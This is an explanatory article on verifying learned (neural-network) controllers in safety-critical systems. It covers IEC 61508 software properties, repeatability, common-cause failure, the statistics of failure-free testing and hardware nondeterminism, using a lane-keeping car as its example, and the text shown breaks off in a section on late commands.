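# Testing and verifying learned control software in safety-critical systems: repeatable results and common-cause failures

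## Learned controllers and what safety engineering asks of their tests

Learned control software controls a machine using behaviour that comes wholly or partly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of it is neural networks. Developers have built it into cars, aircraft, robots and industrial plant, where a wrong command can kill. Safety engineers had established ways of judging control software long before these networks arrived, and two of their requirements are difficult to meet with a trained network. The first is repeatability, which means that the same test, run again under the same stated conditions, should give consistent results. The second is defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two or more redundant units.

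### A car that keeps its lane

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and act on a physical process. Sensors measure the process, a controller computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors, valves or brakes carry out the command. This changes the process, and the sensors measure it again. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes three flows: information from sensors to controller, decisions from controller to actuators, and actions from actuators to the physical world.

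The controller and the physical process it controls form a closed loop. Each command changes what the controller senses next, so errors can build up. For example, a slightly wrong steering angle puts the car in a slightly different place, where the camera takes a different picture, and the controller computes its next command from that picture.

In a car with a lane-keeping controller, a camera photographs the road ahead, the controller computes a steering angle, and a motor turns the wheels. The car must stay within 1.0 m of the lane centre throughout the drive, so the requirement is |y(t)| ≤ 1.0 at every time t, where y(t) is the car's sideways distance from the centre in metres. At 30 metres per second, a car that points one degree away from the lane's direction drifts sideways at about 0.52 metres per second. If it starts from the centre, the controller has roughly 1.9 seconds to correct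 the error before the car breaks the limit.

The car has two learned controllers, A and B. Each is a channel, meaning a unit that can perform the whole safety function alone, so B can keep the car in its lane if A fails.

### How a network learns to steer

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the car's offset in metres with weight 0.5 and its heading error in degrees with weight 0.2, and adds a constant of −0.1. For an offset of 0.4 and a heading error of 1, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, so the neuron outputs 0.3. For an offset of −0.4 and the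 same heading error, the sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as inputs. A deep network has several layers between input and output. For camera images, developers mostly use convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

Training sets the network's weights. In imitation learning, engineers record a human driver and collect N images x₁ to x_N, each paired with the steering angle uᵢ that the driver chose. A training program runs the network f on every image and computes the average squared error, (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − uᵢ)². It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers this error, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network learns without recorded human steering. It steers a car, usually a simulated one, and receives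 a score after each step, for instance 1 − y², which is highest at the lane centre (y = 0). The training program adjusts the weights so that commands that led to higher total scores become more likely.

With either method, nobody writes a rule such as "steer right when the left line comes close". Whatever corresponds to that rule is spread across the weights, and an engineer cannot read it there like a line of code.

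How engineers can test a learned controller depends heavily on whether its weights change after training. In offline training, the developers freeze the weights before the controller goes into service. Zhang and Li conclude that such a network is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and that static verification (analysis without running the system) is therefore possible. The network's formula is deterministic, but a program that computes it on a particular chip may not be. In online training, the network keeps learning in operation, so earlier test results may no longer hold, and engineers need checks that work while the system runs. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used both kinds of training. Channels A and B have fixed weights.

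### Testing, proof and integrity levels

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and judging the results. An engineer might drive the lane-keeping car through 500 bends and count the bends where |y| exceeds 1.0 m. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for all inputs in a stated set. For the car, the set might be every starting offset between −0.3 and 0.3 m at every speed up to 30 m/s. Such a proof covers infinitely many cases, but it applies only to the model, and the real car may differ from the model.

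Many tests take place in simulation, where a program computes the car's motion and generates the images its camera would have taken. Car makers use simulation because road testing is expensive and repeatedly staging near-collisions is dangerous.

Engineers also use "verification" in a wider sense that includes tests, and contrast it with validation. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), verification establishes that a system was built to its specification, and validation establishes that it is the right system for its purpose. A controller that holds the car within the specified 1.0 m on every bend passes verification. If the road is so narrow that a deviation of 0.8 m puts a wheel in the oncoming lane, the same controller fails validation because the specification was wrong.

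Redundancy means providing more units than the task needs, as with channels A and B. Its benefit depends on the channels not failing on the same occasions.

The amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on the risk. *Functional Safety*, a university compendium on safety systems (Lundteigen, 2026), explains the commonly used scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. Analysts choose the level for each safety function by comparing the existing risk with the risk that the owner or the authorities accept. Lundteigen compares the level to the weight of snow a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands. Higher levels require a lower probability of failure and stricter design and testing.

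### IEC 61508 and its properties for software

The scale is part of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on active electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s such systems used electromechanical relays for their logic. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety work, because software was less transparent than wiring and harder to verify, and a software fault could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered it. Industry spent years looking for safe ways to use the new technology before the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of the standard in 1998. The second edition followed in 2010.

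The standard has seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. Part 3 covers any software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one (IEC, 2010). Individual industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

Software needs separate treatment because it does not wear out. A relay may fail at random after years of use, but a wrong line of code fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, in every copy of the program. Engineers call this a systematic fault, and reliability calculations do not always capture it. For software, the standard therefore focuses on how people develop it and on the properties of what they produce. Annex C of Part 3 lists these properties, but IEC (2010) marks the annex "informative", so it is guidance and not binding. The table gives the nine properties that Zhang and Li took from the standard,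 applied to the lane-keeping car.

| Property | What it means for the lane-keeping software |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The design covers every safety requirement, and the tests cover the whole design |
| Correctness | The design and the test results agree with the requirements |
| Freedom from intrinsic design faults | The design introduces no faults of its own |
| Understandability | Engineers can predict the behaviour, including behaviour after a fault |
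| Verifiable and testable design | The structure of the software allows tests and proofs |
| Fault tolerance | The car behaves safely despite internal or external errors |
| Defence against common-cause failure | No single event disables channels A and B together |
| Repeatability | The same tests, run again, give consistent results |
| Precisely defined testing configuration | The test plan fixes the software version, the tools and the environment |

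The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces the annex's scale of rigour for showing that software has these properties. R1 evidence has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with tests that rest on an engineer's judgement. R2 evidence has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests exercised. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof. The annex recommends at least R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4. It also presents the properties as goals that may conflict. For example, defensive code makes a program less simple.

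The guide's criterion for freedom from common-cause failures is that the developer show the coverage of faults to be "objectively complete". For module tests, which test one software unit at a time, the guide gives criteria for completeness and correctness but lists repeatability without any. An assessor learns that tests should be repeatable, but not how many repeats are enough or how much the results may vary. A program that gives identical outputs on every run passes under any threshold. But if the car's largest offset is 0.82 m in one run of a bend and 0.97 m in the next, whether the test counts as repeatable depends on a threshold that the guide doesn't give.

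Common-cause failure has a calculation too, in Annex D of Part 6, but IEC confines it to hardware-related causes.

### What researchers had covered by 2018

Zhang and Li reviewed how far research had come towards these properties for neural networks. They searched six digital libraries for work published between January 2011 and November 2018 and found 950 papers after removing duplicates from 1,046 hits. Screening by title and keywords left 254, by abstract 105, and by introduction and conclusion 27. The reference lists of those 27 papers yielded another 56, about two thirds of the final 83. Most of the 83 were recent, with 68 published since 2016, and 25 were preprints. The field was young when they reviewed it, so the review is not a guide to current research.

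Four of the papers offered only high-level ideas. The authors sorted the other 79 by their main aim into five groups:

- 31 papers tried to make networks interpretable, for example by marking the pixels that most influenced a decision.
- 17 dealt with robustness, above all against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to mislead a network.
- 13 sought to assure safety properties, mostly by formal proof. One of these methods checked a prototype network for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft.
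- 11 worked on resilience to hardware and software failures.
- 7 measured or extended the coverage of tests.

The review then mapped the papers onto the nine properties across four phases of development. It lists three papers as addressing repeatability, all in the module testing and integration phase and none in the later phases of hardware integration and software verification. It lists no papers as addressing defence against common-cause failure. Neither count is a good measure of what research had achieved.

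Zhang and Li list three papers under repeatability, all on automatic test generation. O'Kelly and colleagues wrote a formal language for driving scenarios and connected it to a tool that generates and runs tests. DeepXplore searches for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. DeepTest generates new test inputs and checks whether their outputs satisfy relations that should hold between them. Zhang and Li argue that these papers belong under repeatability because manual testing of networks is almost infeasible, so consistent results from repeated tests require automation.

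Scripting does help with repeatability, because a script can place the simulated car at exactly the same point each time and a person cannot. A formal scenario language also helps, because a second team can run the scenario exactly as the first team wrote it. But generating a test does not show that it will give the same result twice. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 bends overnight and the car leaves its lane on 12 of them. To find out whether the same 12 would fail the next night, someone has to run the same bends again and report the spread. The review's account of the three papers gives no indication of such reruns. The remaining weakness it notes is that generated tests may be biased or miss real-world cases, which concerns completeness. On a strict reading, the number of papers that count towards repeatability may well be zero.

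A precisely defined testing configuration also scored zero, but according to the study, this property was outside the scope of the papers selected. So the zero reflects the selection at least as much as the research.

The count of zero for common-cause failure looks too low. One study built deliberately diverse networks, with different training data, parameters and classification mechanisms, so that a group of them would tolerate faults better. Zhang and Li filed it under fault tolerance. They had some grounds for this, since the 61508 Association also lists redundancy and diversity among strategies for fault tolerance. But the study could also have counted towards common-cause failure, because channels are made different to stop one cause from defeating them all. The mapping allowed a paper to count towards two properties, as DeepXplore does for completeness and repeatability. Another study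 in the review, by Szegedy and colleagues, found that the same small change to an input can make differently trained networks go wrong. This is evidence of a common cause, but the study is listed under interpretability.

The search could easily have missed other relevant papers, such as those on backup networks, because its terms included "safety", "testing" and "deep neural networks" but no word for redundancy, diversity or common causes.

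Even so, the review's underlying complaint holds after a recount. The review found no method that could identify common-cause failure modes in learned software and defend against them, and building diverse networks does not by itself reveal which failures they still share. Its example is DeepXplore, which depends on disagreement between networks and so cannot detect a sensor fault that leads all of them to the same wrong answer. The lane-keeping car has the same problem if its designers rely on comparing A with B. When a dirty lens makes both channels misplace the lane line by the same amount, their steering angles match and the comparison raises no alarm.

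## Why learned control behaviour is hard to verify

Comparing channel A with channel B fails to catch errors caused by a dirty lens because the engineers can check each channel only against the other. Conventional control software has a specification that defines the correct output for every input the software accepts. Nobody has written one for a network that steers from camera images, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of verifying learned control.

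### An incomplete specification

The requirement |y(t)| ≤ 1.0 is precise, but it constrains the car, not the network. Only the training data specify what the network should do, by pairing each image xᵢ with a steering command uᵢ. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) calls such a set of examples a "pointwise" specification. It defines the required output only for the N images in the set.

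The National Academies add that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness. Under this assumption, the right response to an input between two training examples lies between the responses to those examples. If the data pair a gentle left bend with a steering angle of 2 degrees and a sharper one with 6 degrees, a bend between the two should get about 4 degrees. The assumption is reasonable for bends but dangerous at a fork, where steering halfway between left and right points the car at the barrier that separates the two roads.

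The examples can also be wrong. A driver who habitually cuts corners supplies steering angles that teach the network to do the same. And the data may fit more than one rule. The National Academies mention a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. Similarly, if every training road has a guard rail two metres to the right of the lane line, a network that follows the rail may have the same training error as one that follows the line, even though the two would behave differently on a road without a rail.

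### Requirements that stop short of the weights

Aircraft developers normally break a system's requirements down into requirements for each item, then verify each item against its own requirements. For a hand-written lane-keeping program, the 1.0 m limit might lead to a requirement that the line detector locate the line to within 0.1 m. A reviewer can find the function that locates the line and check it.

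Clavière and colleagues argue that this chain breaks at the network. Usually, nobody can state a correct and complete requirement for the network, and training would not guarantee that it met one. The requirement also cannot be refined further inside the network, because no single weight is responsible for the 0.1 m.

A better specification doesn't fully solve the verification problem. Clavière and colleagues use the example of a collision-avoidance controller for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace lookup tables of more than two gigabytes. The tables give a reference answer for each entry, which is far more than the lane-keeping engineers have, but there was still no proof that the networks would prevent every collision. The researchers therefore set out to prove that the whole closed loop was safe, without separate requirements for the networks.

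In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say conventional assurance must show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that any part of the program that comes from no requirement, such as a mathematical library installed whole for a few of its functions, does no harm. No single weight in a trained network comes from a requirement, so under this scheme developers would have to argue that the entire network is harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assuring a critical component requires near-complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

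### More inputs than anyone can try

A small grey image of 200 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has 256²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with about 48,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record. But engineers cannot write a formula that picks out the images of roads, or define mathematically what it means for an image to contain a car.

Testers can define each test case by the driving conditions instead of the image. If they try ten values for each of ten quantities, such as speed, starting offset, the sharpness of the bend, the height of the sun and the wear of the paint, there are ten billion combinations. At ten seconds of simulation per combination, one computer would need about 3,200 years. Trying fewer values of each quantity takes less time but leaves wider gaps between the values tested.

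Whether passing tests at two neighbouring inputs is evidence about the inputs between them depends on the system. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will normally hold 30, so one severe test covers many milder ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software can't be tested this way, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. A ReLU network is slightly more predictable between test points than ordinary code because its output is continuous, but that output can still change very steeply, as adversarial examples show.

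### Judging the result

Each test needs a source of the right answer, called a test oracle, to judge whether the software passed. In a simulated drive, the oracle is simple because the program has the exact offset y(t) and compares it with 1.0. On a real road, engineers need an instrument that is independent of the car's own camera and measures the offset more accurately.

Steering angles for single images are harder to judge, because a human driver's angle is only one of many acceptable answers and two drivers will give different ones. Butler and Finelli (1993) noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, for conventional programs, checking each answer often makes a test much slower than the program's normal operation. When the input is an image, a person may have to do the checking.

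If the oracle misses one failure in ten at random, the engineers need about 11% more tests for the same confidence, which is tolerable. An oracle that misses every failure of one kind, as channel B does when used as an oracle for A, is far worse, because no number of tests will reveal those failures.

### Errors that return through the loop

Suppose a network turns the car half a degree per second too far to the left. At 20 images a second, each image adds a heading error of 0.025 degrees, which a test on single images would probably pass. If nothing corrects the error, the heading drifts in proportion to time and the sideways offset grows with the square of time. At 30 m/s, the offset y(t) is about 0.13 t² metres, and the car exceeds its limit after 2.8 seconds. Another network might make errors of the same size that alternate between left and right from one image to the next. These errors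 nearly cancel, so the car stays close to the centre. Both networks have the same average error size per image, so engineers cannot use that average to determine which car is safe.

The feedback loop also changes which images the controller receives. Human drivers keep near the centre of the lane, so their recordings contain few images taken 0.7 m away from it. A car that drifts that far produces images unlike most of the training data. The steering errors are likely to be larger there, and they push the car farther out. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning encounter more varied positions during training, but the National Academies warn that they too can behave unstably and crash. The engineers therefore have to test whole drives, which takes far more resources than testing on individual images.

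### Conditions that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which a system is used. The National Academies trace it to three causes, any of which could affect the lane-keeping car. Its developers may have recorded no roads with yellow temporary lines. They may have trained it on simulated rain that lacks the glare of real wet asphalt. Or the data may cover every condition but in the wrong proportions, which matters because training tends to make a system more accurate on common cases by making it less accurate on rare ones.

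The proportion of bends with snow can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose a car leaves its lane on 1 in 10,000 dry bends and 1 in 100 snowy ones. If snow covers 0.1% of the bends in the tests, the measured failure rate is about 1 in 9,100. In a winter where snow covers 20% of the bends, the same car with the same weights fails on about 1 in 480, or 19 times as often. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini insist that a reliability figure belongs to a program in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to convert it into a figure for another environment.

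A car could carry a detector that recognises unfamiliar conditions and hands control back to the driver. Engineers can test such a detector only on unfamiliar conditions they have thought of. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the car will meet.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

If nobody can specify the behaviour completely or try every input, engineers can still sample, and estimate how often the car fails. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, n must be large enough to make such a run unlikely for any controller that fails with probability p or more:

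(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If the lane-keeping car completes 500 bends without a failure, its engineers can claim only that it fails on fewer than 3 in 500 bends, or 0.6%. To claim fewer than 1 in 100,000, they need 300,000 bends without a failure. If the car fails once during the test, the number of bends needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

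Civil aviation rules require a much lower failure rate. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which gives a limit of roughly one failure per billion flight hours. With p = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years.

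Even this figure depends on favourable assumptions. The trials must represent real use, which distribution shift undermines. They must also be independent, and an hour of driving at 20 images a second gives far fewer than 72,000 independent trials. The oracle must catch every failure, and the software must not change during the test.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result for a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

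Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from the way the rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. They extended this trend to the failure probability a flight control program would need, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

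Littlewood and Strigini explain that such growth in reliability slows because faults that often cause failures show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In data they cite from large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Their own derivation is Bayesian, meaning it combines what the engineers believed before the test with what the test showed. For an observer with no prior belief, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the lane-keeping car has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and for an even chance of surviving another billion, it would first need a billion failure-free hours.

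*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of RAND (2016), calculates how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars must cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour. Since real cars will have fatal crashes, the paper also estimates the distance needed to measure their death rate to within 20%. This distance is 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and would take the same fleet 400 years. By 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

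The table applies 3/p to several targets. The nuclear figure comes from a British guideline that Littlewood and Strigini cite as an alternative approach. Under this guideline, assessors never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, and the plant's designers had to achieve the remaining safety by means other than the software.

| Target | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
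|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping car, illustrative | 1 in 1,000 bends | 3,000 bends |
| UK nuclear guideline for software | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| Reported crashes, human drivers | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injuries, human drivers | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Deaths, human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
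| Catastrophic failure, civil aircraft | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Through testing before release, a developer can therefore feasibly compare crash and injury rates with those of human drivers, but not the rates of the rarest and worst outcomes. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for all software. They argued that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

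Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot establish by testing that redundant components fail independently when joint failures are very rare. In their example, components A and B each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both components fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure, and assuming independence may overstate the system's safety a thousandfold.

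### Prior evidence, faster tests and larger fleets

Aircraft fly safely even though nobody tested their software for 342,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by the evidence gathered before statistical testing, from hazard analysis, traceable requirements, reviews and proofs. If engineers are 95% confident that this work left no dangerous fault, they can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine that confidence with the test results.

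A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. Let c be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let x be the probability that it nevertheless survives the n hours of testing. After n hours without failure, the probability of surviving 10n more is

(c + (1 − c)x¹¹) / (c + (1 − c)x)

The method is conservative because it uses the value of x that gives the smallest result. For c = 0.95, the result is never below about 0.96. This agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby, who say that n good hours then justify expecting about 10n more. The formula for an observer without prior belief gives 1/11, or about 0.09.

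They combine it with what they call bootstrapping. A new system has few copies in service, so first-year confidence needs to cover only about 100,000 hours of operation, which 10,000 hours of testing would support. The first year's operation then provides evidence for the second year.

However, most of the guarantee's strength comes from c, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If c is 0.95, then even before testing, the system has at least a 95% chance of never failing dangerously. Lowering c to 0.5 reduces the guaranteed figure from 0.96 to about 0.60. Engineers need evidence for c, and a good record on earlier projects is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer without prior belief should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

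The grounds for a high c are weaker still for learned controllers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the method may not apply to these systems because they are poorly suited to the traditional assurance that justifies c. The National Academies state that learned perception will never be perfect. If that is right, c for the lane-keeping network is close to zero, and the method adds almost nothing. A simple, conventionally built component that limits what the network can do might still warrant a high c.

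Another reply is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in this for flight control, where the program handles ten or more inputs a second and each test input takes about as long as it does in flight. With today's computing, a simulator running 100 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers would cover 3 billion hours in 125 days. Methods for simulating rare events can reduce the number of runs further. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, but they argued that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then become the limit. This is a particular problem for a network that steers by images. Three billion simulated hours can bound its failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulated rain lacks the glare of wet asphalt, more hours of simulation won't show how the network responds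 to that glare.

Cars driven by customers avoid that problem. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only 100 vehicles. A fleet of 100,000, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year at 25 miles per hour, would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

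This is a fair correction to the 400 years, but Kalra and Paddock asked what developers can demonstrate before they sell the cars. While a fleet of this size gathers the evidence, the public carries the risk. The target may also be stricter than human performance. Bloomfield and Rushby report wide agreement that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, partly because people would not accept hundreds of deaths a year from driverless cars. For a death rate 100 times lower, the failure-free distance rises to 27.5 billion miles, and the fleet of 100,000 needs 44 years to drive that distance.

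### Why retraining weakens earlier evidence

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same. Developers of learned controllers can rarely keep it unchanged, because vehicles keep encountering situations that the training data lacked. The National Academies treat collecting new cases and retraining as a requirement for systems in such open environments.

Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair to conventional software may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm this fault might do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without failure. But a programmer making such a repair changes a few lines and can often argue that the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so developers cannot point to an untouched part where the old results still hold.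 For example, adding 5,000 images of snowy bends to the training data may improve steering in snow but slightly worsen it in low sun.

On the strictest reading, miles driven by earlier versions don't count as evidence for a retrained one. If the fleet of 100,000 cars receives a new network every month, each version covers about 52 million miles. A month without a death would support only the claim that the cars cause fewer than 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate.

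A network retrained on slightly more data will usually behave much like its predecessor, but it is hard to say how much of the evidence from testing the old version still applies. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity between software products existed. Comparing the networks' weights is a poor substitute, because a small change in weights can greatly change the output on a few images. Developers can rerun their stored tests on each new version, which catches known failures that return but gives much less protection against new ones. The added data is also not the only source of uncertainty, since two training runs on identical data can produce networks that steer differently.

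## What repeatability means and what breaks it

A network with fixed weights may steer differently when engineers repeat a test. The chip's arithmetic, the software's timing and the random numbers used in the test can all change the outcome. Whether the test still counts as repeatable depends on what the engineers expect to stay the same.

### Five claims about a repeated test

Suppose the lane-keeping car drives through the same simulated bend twice. An engineer who calls the test repeatable could mean any of five things.

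| Claim | What must agree between the runs |
|---|---|
| Identical output bits | Every steering command, down to the last binary digit |
| Same trajectory | The offset y(t) at every moment, within a stated tolerance such as 1 cm |
| Same verdict | Whether the car stayed within 1.0 m of the centre |
| Same distribution of verdicts | The share of failures in large batches of runs |
| Same result after retraining | Any of the above, for a network trained afresh by the same method |

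Identical output bits lead to the same simulated trajectory only if each command also takes effect at the same moment and the simulator computes the same motion. The same trajectory usually means the same verdict, except near the limit. With a tolerance of 1 cm, runs that peak at 0.996 m and 1.004 m count as the same trajectory, but only the first passes. Runs with very different trajectories can also get the same verdict, as when peaks of 0.3 m and 0.9 m both pass. A test whose verdict changes from run to run can still have a stable failure rate. Repeatable retraining is a separate claim, because a network can satisfy the other four while its retrained successor behaves quite differently.

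On a real road, the light changes and the camera adds noise, so the network never receives exactly the same image twice. Trajectories from real drives can therefore match only within a tolerance, but engineers can reasonably require bit-identical results from a simulation or a replay of recorded images.

### Repeatable, correct, robust

Repeatability is easy to confuse with determinism, reproducibility, correctness and robustness. Determinism requires exactly the same outputs every time. A result is reproducible if it holds with another simulator, machine or team. A controller is correct if it meets its requirement. A network is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a network f as robust around an input x̂ if every input within a distance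 ε of x̂ gives an output within δ of f(x̂).

Consistent behavior is not evidence that a controller is safe. A controller that always steers two degrees to the right is deterministic, repeatable and reproducible. It is also robust to any change in the image, because its output never changes. But it leaves the lane on every straight road. Its consistency makes that fault easy to find.

Suppose a controller adds a small random amount to each steering angle and leaves the lane in 2% of runs. No two trajectories match, and some runs pass while others fail, but the distribution of verdicts is repeatable. Each batch of 10,000 runs will contain about 200 failures, with a standard deviation of about 14. Testers need large batches to see this, because a batch of 50 runs has a 36% chance of containing no failures.

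A deterministic loop can also be very sensitive to small differences. If every error doubles at each control step, two machines that round one number differently by 10⁻¹⁶ metres will put the car in positions 11 cm apart after 50 steps, which take 2.5 seconds at 20 images a second. The machines don't reproduce each other's results, even though each repeats its own exactly. A good lane-keeping controller mostly shrinks errors by steering back towards the centre, but at a fork in the road a tiny difference can decide which way the car goes.

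### The order of additions

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant binary digits. In double precision there are 53, or about 16 decimal digits. The processor rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form. If the processor adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, it rounds the sum up to 0.30000000000000004, and it rounds up again after adding 0.3. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, their errors cancel and the sum is exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 then gives the stored number closest to 0.6.

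The two results differ by about 10⁻¹⁶, but the order of operations can make a larger difference. Many networks use single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the large numbers are subtracted first.

Each neuron adds up many products, often thousands. A graphics processor (GPU) divides such a sum among many small cores, which add their parts at the same time and then combine the partial sums. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the way GPU libraries divide the sum depends on the type of chip and the size of the calculation. A single device typically repeats its result, but another type of GPU may add in a different order.

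Some GPU programs let each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, and it can change between runs on the same chip. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *TAO* that even repeated runs on the same GPU can differ slightly. The amount of variation depends on the hardware. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 comparison of AI chips, reports that 10,000 runs of one operation gave identical outputs on one platform and three different outputs on AMD hardware.

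### One network, several programs

Developers usually train a network on large machines and then hand it to an inference engine, the software that runs the trained network on the car's chip. The engine may merge layers, and for each layer it selects one of several routines, called kernels. If it selects kernels by timing the candidates, it may select different ones the next time someone builds the same program.

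Most engines can read networks in the ONNX exchange format, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute. Its documentation explains convolution, the central operation of image networks, in a single sentence. Two engines can therefore follow the format and still produce different outputs from the same network and input. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes an early case in which researchers converted a digit-style classifier from one software framework to another. The outputs of the two versions differed more with each layer, until one version labelled an image 0 and the other labelled it 8.

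In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, a preprint from the company Capicú Technologies, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs among them. With the engine's default kernels, all four produced identical bits on 1,000 images. Switching to another set of kernels on one computer changed the output bits for every image but none of the labels. The outputs agreed to 15 of the 23 stored binary digits on average, and to only 3 on the worst image. The disagreement was greatest after the first layer and mostly shrank on the way to the output, unlike in the 2019 case.

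*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) explains that a numerical difference is harmless in a classifier as long as the leading class is well ahead of the others, because the label stays the same. But a steering network outputs an angle, so any difference reaches the wheels. For an angle of 5 degrees, agreement to 15 binary digits limits the difference to about 0.0001 degrees, which feedback would easily correct. Agreement to 3 binary digits allows a difference of up to 0.5 degrees, which could noticeably change the trajectory.

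### Late commands

The lane-keeping network must process each image within 50 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 1.5 m. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) explain in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that designers of deep learning software and accelerators optimise the average computing time rather than the longest. Delays therefore vary a lot, especially when several networks share a chip.

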